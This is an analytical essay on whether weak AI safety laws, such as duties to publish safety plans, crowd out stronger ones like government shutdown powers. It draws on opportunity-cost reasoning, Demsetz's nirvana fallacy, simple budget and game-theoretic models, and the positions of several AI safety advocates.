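# When a Weak Safety Measure Crowds Out a Stronger One: Attainable Alternatives and Society's Appetite for Safety

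## What it means for a weak safety measure to crowd out a strong one

Crowd-out occurs when adopting a weak safeguard makes a stronger one less likely, delays it or narrows its scope. The idea can apply wherever governments regulate a danger in stages, and in recent years it has become a frequent objection to modest laws on artificial intelligence (AI).

A legislature that takes up AI at the end of 2026 faces this problem. It can pass a law that requires developers to publish their plans for keeping AI systems safe. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state lawmaker, intends to bring back a similar bill in the coming session, which would also make companies report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But publishing a plan does not by itself give any official the power to stop a dangerous system. A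 bill in the US House of Representatives would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, and a company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Some safety advocates object to publication laws because they expect them to take the place of laws that could stop a system. Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha, founders of a nonprofit called the Transparency Coalition, expressed a similar fear in August 2024. Lobbying had stripped a California AI bill of its new enforcement agency and of the state attorney general's power to sue a negligent developer before any harm occurred. In *California SB 1047*, Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) feared that passing what remained would let lawmakers ignore AI in later sessions, in the mistaken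 belief that the bill "took care of all that". The article also expresses the opposite hope, that the weakened bill would become a foundation for later rules, but gives no evidence on which outcome was likelier.

### The terms

A safety measure is weak if it lowers a risk by less than another measure under discussion, so the same law can be weak in one argument and strong in another. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, a 2025 bill, describes a requirement to publish safety protocols with no particular standards for what they must contain. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, compares it with a New York bill that would have made companies adopt reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The California bill is weak compared with the New York bill, which may itself be weak compared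 with a federal power to shut systems down.

A strong measure is the safeguard that someone expects to lose if the weak measure is adopted. Anyone who objects to the weak measure for this reason has to name that safeguard. If they say only "something better", there is no text, sponsor or cost to examine, so nobody can estimate how much less likely the weak measure has made it.

Crowd-out can be partial or total. A weak law might delay a strong one from 2028 to 2031, or reduce the number of companies it covers from fifty to five. People on both sides tend to argue as if the strong law either passes intact or not at all, so they overlook cases where the weak law does moderate damage.

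Any damage a weak measure does by crowding out a strong one is an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best attainable alternative that a choice gives up. In *Opportunity Cost*, Henderson gives the example of someone who goes to a film when the next-best option was reading a book at home. That person gives up the money spent and the pleasure of the book, but the cost doesn't also include the concert or the walk they might have chosen, because only the best alternative counts. Henderson also explains that a student's room and board are not a cost of going to college, because somebody has to pay for them whether or not the student enrolls. Likewise, if a strong law would have failed in any case, its absence is a misfortune, perhaps a grave one, but not a cost of the weak law.

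This is why the definition includes the word "attainable". A measure is attainable if it is technically workable and has a real chance of being adopted and kept while it can still help. A shutdown law is not attainable if engineers cannot build a switch that works reliably, if no majority will vote for it, if the next legislature would repeal it before it had any effect, or if it would arrive after the accident. The best attainable alternative is therefore the best outcome people could have had without the weak measure, and it may fall far short of the ideal. Weak measures have to meet the same conditions. An earlier version of Fiefia's Utah bill died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

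The remaining term is safety appetite, the total burden that a society, government or company will accept for the sake of safety. This burden includes money, delay, products that never reach the market, and the political trouble of forcing unwilling companies to comply. The nearest existing idea is the *alignment tax*, which AI safety researchers define as the extra cost of building an AI system that is aligned (one that reliably does what people intend) compared with one that is not. Safety appetite is the limit on how large a tax people will accept. The researcher Paul Christiano separates two ways of dealing with the tax: getting developers to pay it, and making it smaller.

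Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranked strategies by the political will each requires, and the time available for safety work varied widely among them. With strong international cooperation, he envisaged ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled transition. With only the US government behind the effort, he envisaged one to three years. A leading company acting alone might use its lead of two to nine months over its rivals for safety work. Where a company's leadership hardly cares about safety, a small internal team has to make do with limited computing power. These are scenarios, not forecasts, but they illustrate how much a measure's feasibility can depend on the appetite for safety.

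### A claim about what would have happened otherwise

To say that a weak law crowded out a strong one is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the weak law, which can't be observed. Economists face the same difficulty with opportunity cost. In a 1994 textbook excerpted by Mises Wire, William McEachern called the forgone alternative "the road not taken" and noted that people seldom know its actual value.

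The absence of a strong law after a weak one is poor evidence of crowd-out. Suppose that a strong law has a 20 percent chance of passing if the legislature does nothing now, and a 15 percent chance if it first passes a weak law. The weak law removes a quarter of the strong law's chance of passing, which is a sizable crowd-out effect. Of 100 legislatures that pass the weak law, about 85 will end up without the strong one. But about 80 of those would have ended up without it anyway, assuming that the weak law never helps a strong one pass. An observer who blamed the weak law every time would be right in only about 5 of the 85 cases.

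Supporters of gradual regulation can make the opposite error. When a strong law follows a weak one, they may take the sequence as proof that the weak law did no harm, though the strong law might have come sooner or covered more without it.

California's experience shows that legislatures can fall short of a strong safety measure for reasons unconnected with a weak one. The governor vetoed the 2024 bill that had worried Eleveld and Jaisimha, so the weak measure in their argument never took effect. Its successor was the 2025 publication bill, which the California State Assembly's analysis describes as narrower. If the governor had signed the earlier bill and the legislature had then added only a publication duty, critics would have had what looked like a clear case of crowd-out. Yet the legislature stopped at a publication duty even though the earlier bill had not become law. Signing that bill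 could still have been harmful, since it might have changed what legislators did next.

Better evidence requires comparing similar places with and without the weak law, or comparing people randomly assigned to hear or not hear about a weak measure before they give an opinion on a strong one.

### What a weak measure can use up

To crowd out a strong measure, a weak one must also use up something the strong one needs. This could be advocates' time and money, the support of the public and legislators, or the legal room for further rules. These resources behave differently enough that an argument about one often fails for another.

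A weak measure most plainly crowds out a strong one by using up advocates' time and money. A small organization that spends a year drafting and lobbying for a publication law cannot spend that year on a shutdown law. It loses much less if it only issues a statement supporting somebody else's bill, which takes an afternoon. Fighting a weak bill takes time from other work too, just as supporting one does. The newsletter writer Zvi warned in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that safety advocates would need to fight a federal bill of this type in the last weeks of the 2026 Congress. But advocates control how they use their time and money, so a group that thinks a publication law is a poor use of its staff can decline to work on it and still let others pass it.

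Nobody controls the support of the public and of legislators in that way. Eleveld and Jaisimha worried that this support would shrink if people believed the problem was already solved. Weariness could also reduce it, since voters or companies that have accepted one set of burdens may refuse another even though they know the danger remains. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus backed the weakened California bill but worried that people would lose interest in the harms it left out. However, in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, he expected this to happen once the bill "is – or is not – passed". If attention fades whichever way the vote goes, then the campaign used it up, and passing the bill did not reduce it further.

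Support also changes for reasons unrelated to earlier laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. A legislator who voted for a weak law in 2025 and favors a strong one in 2027 may simply be responding to such polls.

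Legal room is the freedom that the law leaves for further rules, and it can disappear even while support for stricter rules is growing. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy organization, warns of a federal law that requires basic disclosures and restricts states' ability to demand more. It considers this combination as harmful as no regulation. A higher-level law overriding a lower one is called preemption. Ceiling preemption bars states from setting stricter rules, while floor preemption sets a federal minimum and lets stricter state rules stand. A law requiring publication can therefore close off a great deal of legal room or none, depending on how it is drafted. One House bill, as introduced, would have barred new state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but a revision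 that one of its sponsors outlined in November 2026 would let more protective state laws stand, Broadband Breakfast reported.

Even a temporary ceiling can matter. Keith reported that Fiefia objected to a federal proposal's three-year bar on state rules, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Strong measures can also block other rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give the federal government power to block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws.

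### A running example

Invented figures make it possible to compare the competing views of crowd-out by arithmetic. Suppose society's safety appetite is 10 units, meaning it will bear up to 10 units of burden for safety. A unit combines money, delay and political trouble. Removing one point of risk lowers the probability of a catastrophe by one percentage point.

| Measure | Cost in units | Reduction in risk, in points |
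|---|---|---|
| Weak measure | 3 | 2 |
| Strong measure | 8 | 10 |
| Strong measure, cheaper variant | 6 | 10 |
| Strong measure, dearer variant | 12 | 10 |

The weak measure can stand for a duty to publish safety plans, and the strong one for a power to stop a dangerous system. The strong measure has three possible prices because people seldom know what such a rule will cost until they have drafted it and engineers have tried to comply. The price is low if companies can already halt their systems cleanly and high if they have to rebuild them first. The variants differ only in this price.

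The table does not include the probability that the legislature will pass each measure, or show whether the 10 units of appetite stay at 10 after the legislature acts. It also leaves out advocates' budgets and legal room, which are hard to convert into units of appetite.

### Three views

On one view, adopting a weak safety measure loses nothing unless a stronger one was attainable. The law professor Peter Salib defended a form of this view in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (June 2025), arguing that rejecting an imperfect law makes sense only for someone who can describe a better one and has reason to expect the legislature to offer it.

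The fixed-appetite view, which concerns the 10 units, is that a society will bear a set total cost and that whatever the weak measure costs comes out of that total.

According to the expandable-appetite view, society's appetite for safety can grow, because of the measure or because of events around it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* allows for such growth, saying that political will "might change dramatically" as AI starts to transform the world.

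The attainability view is compatible with either assumption about appetite. Much of the disagreement over partial safeguards is between people who share that view but make different assumptions about appetite, often without saying so.

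## The view that crowd-out needs an attainable alternative

The argument for the attainability view takes three steps:

1. A choice costs only the value of the best attainable alternative that it gives up.
2. A measure that nobody could have obtained is not an attainable alternative.
3. Therefore, if nobody could have obtained the strong measure, its absence is not a cost of adopting the weak one.

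The first premise restates the definition of opportunity cost, and the second follows from the meaning of "attainable", so an opponent of weak laws gains little by attacking either. The main dispute is over whether the "if" condition in the conclusion is met. Whether anyone could have obtained a power to shut down dangerous AI systems is an empirical question that depends on votes, engineering and timing.

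### Demsetz and the nirvana approach

A version of this argument appears in a dispute among economists about invention. Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that a free-enterprise economy would invest too little in new knowledge. He concluded that the best allocation would require the government, or some other agency not run for profit, to finance research. Harold Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, objected that examining only the market cannot show whether government would do better. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a chapter sympathetic to Demsetz, likens Arrow to a skating judge who watches one of two contestants perform and then awards the prize to the other.

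Demsetz called this way of reasoning the nirvana approach. People who reason this way compare an existing arrangement with an ideal, find a gap, and infer that the existing arrangement is inefficient. Demsetz recommended comparing arrangements that could exist. In a passage that *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes, he still allowed people to measure how far each practical option falls short of an ideal and pick the one likely to fall short by the least. So someone who wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI can judge two bills by how close each would come to the effects of a halt. But it would be a mistake to treat the halt itself as a third option when governments won't agree to it.

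Demsetz named three fallacies that the nirvana approach encourages, all of which appear in arguments about safety laws. The "grass is always greener" fallacy is to assume that an alternative works well because the existing arrangement works badly. Advocates commit it when they dismiss a publication law as unenforceable but take for granted that a new agency would use shutdown powers competently. The "people could be different" fallacy is to rely on people behaving differently from how they actually behave. Demsetz pointed out that government employees dislike risk just as private employees do. He thought politicians held back improvements to the postal service that might eliminate postal workers' jobs because they feared losing elections. A plan for a strong AI law rests on the same fallacy if it works only once legislators stop caring about reelection.

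The remaining error, the "free lunch" fallacy, is to ignore what the alternative would cost. Arrow had complained that markets lacked certain contracts for shifting risk from one person to another. Demsetz replied that if such contracts cost more to create than they are worth, their absence is not a defect. He compared them to iron ore that companies leave in the ground because mining it costs too much.

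The comparison with ore fits safety measures only in part. Ore that costs more to mine than it would sell for is better left in the ground. But a strong safety measure may be worth far more than it costs and still be unattainable, because the companies that would pay for it can block it. Advocates then have good reason to keep trying to make it attainable, even though the weak measure didn't cause its absence.

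Demsetz also put the burden of proof on the critic. In a passage reproduced in *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015), he grants that a better arrangement for handling risk may well exist. But he says Arrow had not demonstrated one, so Arrow's charge of inefficiency was at best "premature". Salib likewise demands that critics of an imperfect AI law describe a better one they could expect to get.

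This rule is sensible in a debate but less useful to a legislator who has to vote. A shutdown law might be able to pass even if a critic hasn't proved that it could, and even a modest chance of a much stronger law can be worth more than a small certain gain.

Demsetz's example of a credible proposal was the removal of a legal monopoly. He accepted it because the government can abolish the monopoly and because the competition that would replace it works in fairly predictable ways. A proposed AI agency would need to satisfy both conditions. It is a poor comparator if no legislature will create it, or if nobody can say how it would recognize a dangerous system.

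### Votes and working hours

Supporting a weak safety measure can crowd out a stronger one only if the two compete. For example, an advocate might want an international agreement banning superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe. In 2025 this advocate could have endorsed California's SB 53, the publication bill, without taking votes away from a ban, because the California legislature was not choosing between the two.

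Lobbying for SB 53 takes the advocate's time away from the campaign for a ban. The legislature's best alternative to SB 53 may have been no law at all, but the advocate could have worked on another campaign instead. Showing that the bill didn't crowd out a stronger law therefore doesn't show that the advocate spent the month well.

In the running example, the strong measure removes 10 points of risk and the weak one only 2. Time spent on the weak measure is therefore equally worthwhile only if it raises the chance of passage five times as much as the same time spent on the strong one. Suppose a month of lobbying would make the weak measure 5 percentage points more likely to pass, or the strong measure 2 points more likely. The month is better spent on the strong measure, because the expected reduction in risk is 0.2 points rather than 0.1. If the same month would make the weak measure 15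 points more likely to pass, it is better spent on the weak measure, where the expected reduction is 0.3 points.

People who agree on all this can still disagree about where to work. Those who favor strong campaigns argue that weak rules are unlikely to prevent a catastrophe by themselves and that there may be little time left to pass better ones. Those who favor weak campaigns can reply that their gains are achievable now. The choice also depends on the person making it. A specialist in state disclosure law may be able to improve a publication bill considerably but have no influence over a treaty. Someone can, without contradiction, be glad when weak laws pass, endorse them publicly, and spend each additional hour on stronger ones.

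Endorsement has a small drawback too. An audience that has heard someone call for a worldwide ban may be confused to hear the same person praise a duty to publish documents, though probably not very, since most people understand accepting a partial improvement. A reporting law could also make a ban easier to enforce, because it could start to collect the information a government would need about which companies can build advanced systems.

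The claim that a weak bill has no stronger rival usually refers only to the current session. Suppose a legislature would reject a shutdown law in 2027 but pass one in 2029, unless it had passed a publication law in the meantime. If it does pass the publication law, that law crowds out an attainable shutdown law, even though the two bills never appeared on the same agenda. To rule out crowd-out, a defender of the publication law has to consider the whole period in which a shutdown law could still help.

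### The choice of comparator

Defenders of a weak measure can also apply the attainability argument to the wrong alternative. Suppose a worldwide halt would remove 30 points of risk, but no group of governments would agree to it. A law requiring companies to test their systems and withhold any that fail would remove 5 points, and the legislature would have passed it if the sponsors had held out for it. Instead, the sponsors settled for a publication law that removes 2 points, and the legislature moved on to other subjects.

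The publication law displaced the testing law, so the legislature gave up a reduction of 5 points to get a reduction of 2, leaving people 3 points worse off than they could have been. A defender of the publication law might say that it did no harm because the halt was never available. The defender would be right about the halt, but the 3-point loss is measured against the testing law.

Critics of weak laws invite this reply when they say the lost alternative was a halt. This makes the loss seem to be 30 points rather than 5, but it also lets defenders dismiss the whole complaint by pointing out that a halt was impossible. Neither side then has to discuss the testing law, which was the real loss.

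To avoid this, people on both sides need to ask which measure between the weak one and the ideal was the best that could have passed. Often it will be the same bill with one more clause, such as a requirement for outside audits. Claims about these alternatives are also easier to check. A sponsor can get a meaningful answer by asking colleagues whether an audit clause would lose their votes, but would learn very little by asking state legislators about a worldwide halt.

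Looking for near alternatives creates a difficulty for defenders, because almost any law could have been slightly stronger, and a determined critic can nearly always find an attainable improvement that the sponsors failed to secure. The answer is to ask how much that improvement would have reduced risk. If an audit clause would have removed another half a point of risk, the loss from settling for the bill without it was half a point. That is a reason to bargain harder over the clause, but not to vote against a bill that removes 2 points when the fuller version is no longer on offer.

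### Harm without a rival

The discussion so far has assumed that the weak measure does some good by itself. If it makes people less safe than having no measure would, the attainability argument is no defense, because a legislature can always choose to do nothing.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a game-theoretic model in which this happens. One company, the generalist, builds a general-purpose AI system and brings it to some level of safety. A second company, the specialist, then adapts the system for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can add more safety. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies agree in advance how to share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for either company or both.

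In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose the companies share revenue equally. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, because any more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's final safety level is 0.50, and each company earns 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625, and makes a profit of about 0.19.

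Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist, and only the specialist, to reach 0.49. The rule looks harmless because the product already exceeds it. But the generalist now has a profitable way to cut costs:

1. The generalist stops spending on safety and hands over a system at level 0.
2. The specialist must bring the system all the way to 0.49 or leave the market. Doing so costs 0.240 and earns 0.245, so the specialist stays for a tiny profit.
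3. The generalist collects 0.245 and spends nothing, which beats its earlier profit of 0.19.

The product ends up at 0.49, slightly less safe than it was without the rule. The generalist could not have done this in an unregulated market, because the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25 and the generalist's half of the revenue would have fallen to 0.125.

Applying the formulas of Laufer and colleagues to other floors, still with an equal split, shows which rules do damage.

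| Floor for the specialist | Safety added by the generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 |

A floor of 0.30 has no effect, because the generalist would earn only 0.15 by relying on it. Floors between 0.375 and 0.50 reduce safety, and the lowest of them reduce it most, by almost a quarter. A floor of 0.50 or more can't make the product less safe, since the specialist has to meet the floor to sell it.

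Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this simple form, however the revenue is split, some floor on the specialist reduces safety, as long as both companies receive a share. They also show that regulating both companies can help everyone. With a floor of 0.50 for the generalist and 1.00 for the specialist, the product reaches 1.00 and each company's profit rises to 0.25. An informal promise between the companies could not achieve this, because the specialist would profit by breaking it once the generalist had invested.

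These are theorems about a model, without evidence that real companies have behaved this way. The model also assumes that customers pay for safety, which is why the companies invest in it voluntarily. If customers pay little to prevent a rare catastrophe, a weak rule may have little voluntary spending to displace.

The finding covers fewer laws than the paper's title suggests. The damage in the model comes from a floor that applies only to specialists, whereas a duty on the developers of the most powerful systems to publish safety plans falls on generalists. The finding should worry people about rules for particular uses of AI, such as in hospitals or banks, that are set a little below the safety products already achieve. A legislature considering such a rule can't excuse it by saying that regulating generalists is politically impossible, because it could also do nothing, which would leave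 the product at 0.50.

Safety measures can also backfire through risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer system by using it more dangerously. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving less carefully. Researchers have since reported strong evidence of the effect in NASCAR racing, though many studies in other settings have found little or none. Similarly, an AI company whose new training method makes its systems more reliable might release a more powerful system than it would otherwise have risked.

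A small model shows how far this could go. Let S be the amount of safety work that others have done and C the capability of the system that a company releases. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), which falls with more capability and rises with more safety work. The company receives C + 1 if there is no catastrophe and nothing if there is one. The 1 is the value it places on a world without the new system. The company maximizes its expected payoff by choosing C = S − 1, as long as S is at least 1.

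With safety work S at 2, the company releases a system of capability 1, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 61 percent. Doubling S to 4 would raise that chance to 78 percent if the company released the same system. Instead it releases a system of capability 3, and the chance falls to 47 percent. This much larger increase in capability is correct by the company's own standards, because each increase now adds less danger than before.

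This result depends on the company always having something to gain from more capability. If a law or a technical limit held C at 1, the additional safety work would deliver the full improvement to 78 percent. In aviation, the earliest airplanes were so dangerous that few people would fly in them, and making them safer probably led to more crashes because it led to far more flights. Today an airline would gain little from flying recklessly, so safety improvements mostly make passengers safer. Compensation in AI should likewise be strongest where fear of an accident is holding a company back from something very profitable. Even there, the company takes time to adjust, and the measure reduces risk until it does.

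False reassurance is worse. Suppose that S is still 2 but the company believes it has risen to 4. It releases the system of capability 3, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe drops from 61 percent to 22 percent. A publication law could contribute to this if executives or officials took a thorough-looking safety plan as proof that a system was safe. It could also have the opposite effect if it exposed poor test results that made a company more cautious. Which happens depends on what companies have to publish and how people read it. Either effect would matter just as much if no stronger law had ever been possible.

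## The view that society's appetite for safety is fixed

Passing a useful but weak safety law can do more harm than good if it uses up society's willingness to accept a stronger one. People who hold the fixed-appetite view expect this to happen often, because they think each burden a society accepts makes it less willing to accept the next.

### Reasons to think the appetite is fixed

Making a safety law takes legislators' time, which is scarce. *Against AI Half Measures* (Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, 2025) points out that US state lawmakers often work on many issues at once, in short sessions and with few staff. A committee with time for only one AI bill in a session cannot hold proper hearings on both a publication duty and a shutdown power.

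Legislative time is limited, but each session brings more. A publication law that fills the 2027 calendar therefore delays a shutdown bill until 2028 or 2029 but doesn't block it permanently. The delay does serious harm only if the danger arrives in the meantime, which many advocates of strong AI laws expect.

Tolerance of cost does not renew in the same way, because companies keep paying for a rule every year it stays in force. If a company decides whether to leave a state based on all of its rules together, each new rule brings the company closer to leaving. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (2025) described lawmakers and the technology industry as playing a game of chicken over this, and asked how far the state could go before its biggest source of tax revenue began to leave.

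California's legislators behaved as though they were near such a limit. While considering SB 53, the publication bill, they removed a requirement for independent audits that would not have applied until 2030. They also raised the annual revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* (2025). These changes suggest that the sponsors could not get everything they wanted in this bill. They are weaker evidence that all AI laws draw on one fixed appetite for safety, because legislators who dislike audits would reject them even if the state had no other AI law.

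The remaining reason is complacency, which was what worried Eleveld and Jaisimha about California's weakened 2024 bill. Hartzog and colleagues, who are legal scholars rather than campaigners for a halt, have the same worry about rules on transparency, bias and ethics. These rules may fail to protect people while giving the impression "that lawmakers have done enough".

The AI Now Institute gives an example from facial recognition. In 2019, as more people called for bans on its use in areas such as policing, several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and said they supported it. Many advocates wanted a ban on police use, but Washington State eventually passed a Microsoft-backed law that provided for optional audits and consultation. The institute presents the law as a soft measure that undercut a bolder one, but offers no evidence that the ban could have passed.

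Companies can also claim that a problem is under control before any weak law exists. In 2024 OpenAI sent a letter opposing SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. The letter listed the company's own safety work and pointed to pending bills in Congress, "as if to imply the situation is being handled", according to *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*. Defeating a weak law therefore doesn't stop companies from making this argument, because they can use a voluntary policy or a pending bill just as effectively.

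### What advocates of a halt say

Several people who want to stop the development of the most advanced AI object to half measures, but mostly for reasons other than the worry that half measures use up the available will to act. They might seem the group most likely to have that worry.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide and believes that nothing less will save humanity. It fears that ordinary politics will leave most legislation "ground down into ineffective compromises". It wants to convince policymakers that misaligned systems smarter than people would kill everyone, and expects them to pass strong enough laws once they understand this. MIRI is objecting to how legislatures dilute bills, and it assumes that political will can grow enormously once people grasp the danger.

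Leahy and Gabe, who argued in 2023 for stopping progress toward human-level AI, objected to responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise to add safeguards as their systems become more capable. They reported that people kept citing the policies to them as proof of "an acceptable way to continue scaling", which made a stop look unnecessary. They also complained that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had used his company's policy to portray a moratorium as extreme. A policy could do the harm they describe even if it cost the company nothing and changed nothing about its work, because it could still make a moratorium look unreasonable by comparison.

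Alfour, of the campaign group ControlAI, is concerned about a different shortage, that of funding, talent and attention within the AI safety movement. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), he argues that technical testing and cautious policy work have "diverted resources away" from telling lawmakers plainly about the risk of extinction. He thinks lawmakers are easy to persuade, and reports that ControlAI briefed more than 150 of them in the UK in little over a year and won the support of 112 for its campaign. A commenter on the essay counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the supporters, and doubted that signing a statement showed much commitment.

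Dickens, who wants a global ban on superintelligent AI, comes closest to the view that society's appetite for safety is fixed. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, he lists "regulation fatigue" among the drawbacks of weak rules. But he finds the evidence unclear on whether weak rules reduce or increase support for strong ones, and he is glad when weak rules pass.

None of these advocates claims that society has a set amount of will and that half measures use it up, and such a claim would weaken their case. A worldwide halt would be among the most demanding safety measures anyone has proposed, and MIRI concedes that the sweeping legislation it wants does not seem close. If the present appetite is too small for a halt and cannot grow, a halt is unattainable whether or not legislatures pass weak laws. The fixed-appetite view better supports people who want something only moderately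 stronger than what is on offer, such as an audit requirement.

### The budget model

In a simple model of this view, let B be society's total appetite for safety, w the amount the weak measure uses up, and s the amount the strong measure would use up. Assume that society will accept any measure that uses up no more appetite than society has left.

1. If the legislature has not passed the weak measure, it can pass the strong one as long as s is no greater than B.
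2. Once it has passed the weak measure, the remaining appetite is B − w, so it can pass the strong one only if s is no greater than B − w.
3. The weak measure therefore crowds out the strong one only if B − w < s ≤ B.

In the running example, B is 10 and w is 3, so the weak measure crowds out strong measures that require more than 7 units but no more than 10. The table compares the total reduction in risk with and without the weak measure, assuming that when the legislature passes both measures, the total is the sum of their separate reductions.

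| Cost of the strong measure | Without the weak measure | With the weak measure | Effect of the weak measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units | 10 points | 12 points | Gain of 2 |
| 8 units | 10 points | 2 points | Loss of 8 |
| 12 units | 0 points | 2 points | Gain of 2 |

The legislature can still pass the 6-unit measure because the two together use only 9 units. The 8-unit measure would bring the total to 11, so the legislature can no longer pass it. The 12-unit measure could not have passed even alone, so the weak measure gives people a small protection they would otherwise have lacked. So even under the assumption most favorable to critics of weak laws, a weak measure crowds out a stronger one only when the stronger one requires a number of units within a certain range. But the loss within that range is four times as large as the gain outside it.

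The band of strong measures at risk is as wide as the number of units the weak measure uses. A larger appetite moves the band upward without widening it. If B were 20, the weak measure could crowd out strong measures that need between 17 and 20 units. A weak measure that uses fewer units narrows the band. A publication duty that used only 1 unit would leave room for the 8-unit measure and could crowd out only those that need more than 9.

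Critics who call a publication law toothless cannot easily also argue that it exhausts the industry's tolerance for regulation. Semafor reported that Anthropic supported SB 53 on the ground that the bill would formalize what it and other AI companies already did. If that is right, the law adds little to those companies' costs and probably uses up little of their tolerance.

The critic can reply that a law may use up more appetite than the burden it places on companies. Suppose that companies bear 3 units of burden, but the law's sponsors announce a historic achievement and voters feel that society has made a 5-unit effort. Then w is 5, and the 5 units of appetite that remain are too few even for the 6-unit strong measure. On this account, the most damaging weak laws are those that look much more demanding than they are. A dull technical statute might leave more appetite for later rules than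 a celebrated one with the same contents.

Weak measures can also accumulate. A legislature that passes one 3-unit measure has 7 units left and can still pass the strong measure, which uses 6. If it passes a second 3-unit measure, it has only 4 left and can no longer pass the strong one. Judged by itself, the first measure crowded out nothing, but without it the second would have been harmless too. Whether the strong measure can pass depends on the total units used by everything the legislature passes before it. Critics of gradual regulation therefore have a stronger case against a long series of weak laws than against any one of them.

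In the model, only adopted measures use up society's appetite for safety, but a failed campaign may use up goodwill as well. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centers, which would stop much of the progress in AI. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue* (2026), argues that such proposals will probably fail and leave a much worse political environment for AI policy. If he is right, a campaign for the 12-unit measure could keep society from adopting the 8-unit one, even without a weak law.

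### Replacing the weak measure or building on it

The calculation so far assumes that the weak measure continues to use up part of society's appetite for safety, and that the strong measure uses up as much as it would alone. Neither has to be true. In the running example, the 3-unit and 8-unit measures together exceed the appetite by one unit, so saving one unit is enough to make room for the strong measure.

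One way to save the strong measure is to repeal the weak one when the strong one passes. Suppose 2 of the weak measure's 3 units pay for continuing expenses, such as the salaries of people who write reports, and 1 has already been spent on hearings and setting up new procedures. Repeal frees the 2 units, leaving 9 for the strong measure. Society loses 2 points of protection from the weak measure and gains 10 from the strong one.

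Repeal works less well if most of the cost came at the beginning, because a company that has already rebuilt its computer systems to comply with a law does not get that money back. Repeal also does little to restore public concern that the weak measure used up, since it will not make voters who believe the problem is solved worry again. Repeal also takes legislators' time, though they can save most of it by putting the repeal in the same bill as the new rule.

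The strong measure can also contain the weak one. ARI criticized SB 53 for lacking robust outside verification and noted that legislators from both parties, in states such as Illinois and Michigan, had introduced bills requiring third-party audits. Auditors can't check whether a company follows its safety plan unless it has one, so a state that already requires companies to publish their plans can add audits without making them pay for the plans again.

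Suppose the strong measure uses 8 units of society's appetite for safety, including 3 for writing and publishing plans, which the weak law also requires. Once the weak law has passed, the strong measure uses only 5 more, so the total is 8, the same as if the legislature had passed the strong measure at once. When the strong measure includes everything in the weak one, the weak one cannot crowd it out, however many units each uses. Partial overlap narrows the range in which crowding out can happen. If the two measures share only 1 unit, the strong measure adds 7, which is exactly what remains, so it still fits.

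Several proposals for AI have this structure. Despite its distrust of compromise, MIRI asks governments and companies to install an "off-switch", meaning international controls on computing power and procedures for halting dangerous development if governments later decide to do so. A halt would need those controls anyway, so governments that built them early would already have done part of the work. Dickens similarly suggests that later laws could use the results of required tests for dangerous capabilities to force a shutdown when a system meets certain criteria.

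The overlap can be smaller than it looks. Under SB 53, as ARI pointed out, a company can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. If a later law set the standards that SB 53 lacks, companies with thin plans would have to write new ones and pay much of the cost again. Sponsors of a weak law can reduce this waste by asking for information in a form that an auditor or a future regulator could use. This may cut the second law's cost considerably while adding little to the first's.

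### A company's safety budget

The budget model fits best where one party can shift its appetite for safety from one measure to another. In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (Redwood Research, 2026), AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris considers when an AI company offers this kind of choice. He describes developers as trading safety against usefulness, and calls the usefulness they will sacrifice their "safety budget".

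His clearest example of a company that cares less about safety than its critics do involves direct negotiation. Suppose valuable employees can threaten to quit unless management makes the company's systems safer. Management agrees to changes "up to a fixed total cost" to its own objectives and lets the employees choose them. The employees will then pick the changes that add the most safety per unit of cost. Because they work there, they are also well placed to know what to ask for and to check that management keeps its promise.

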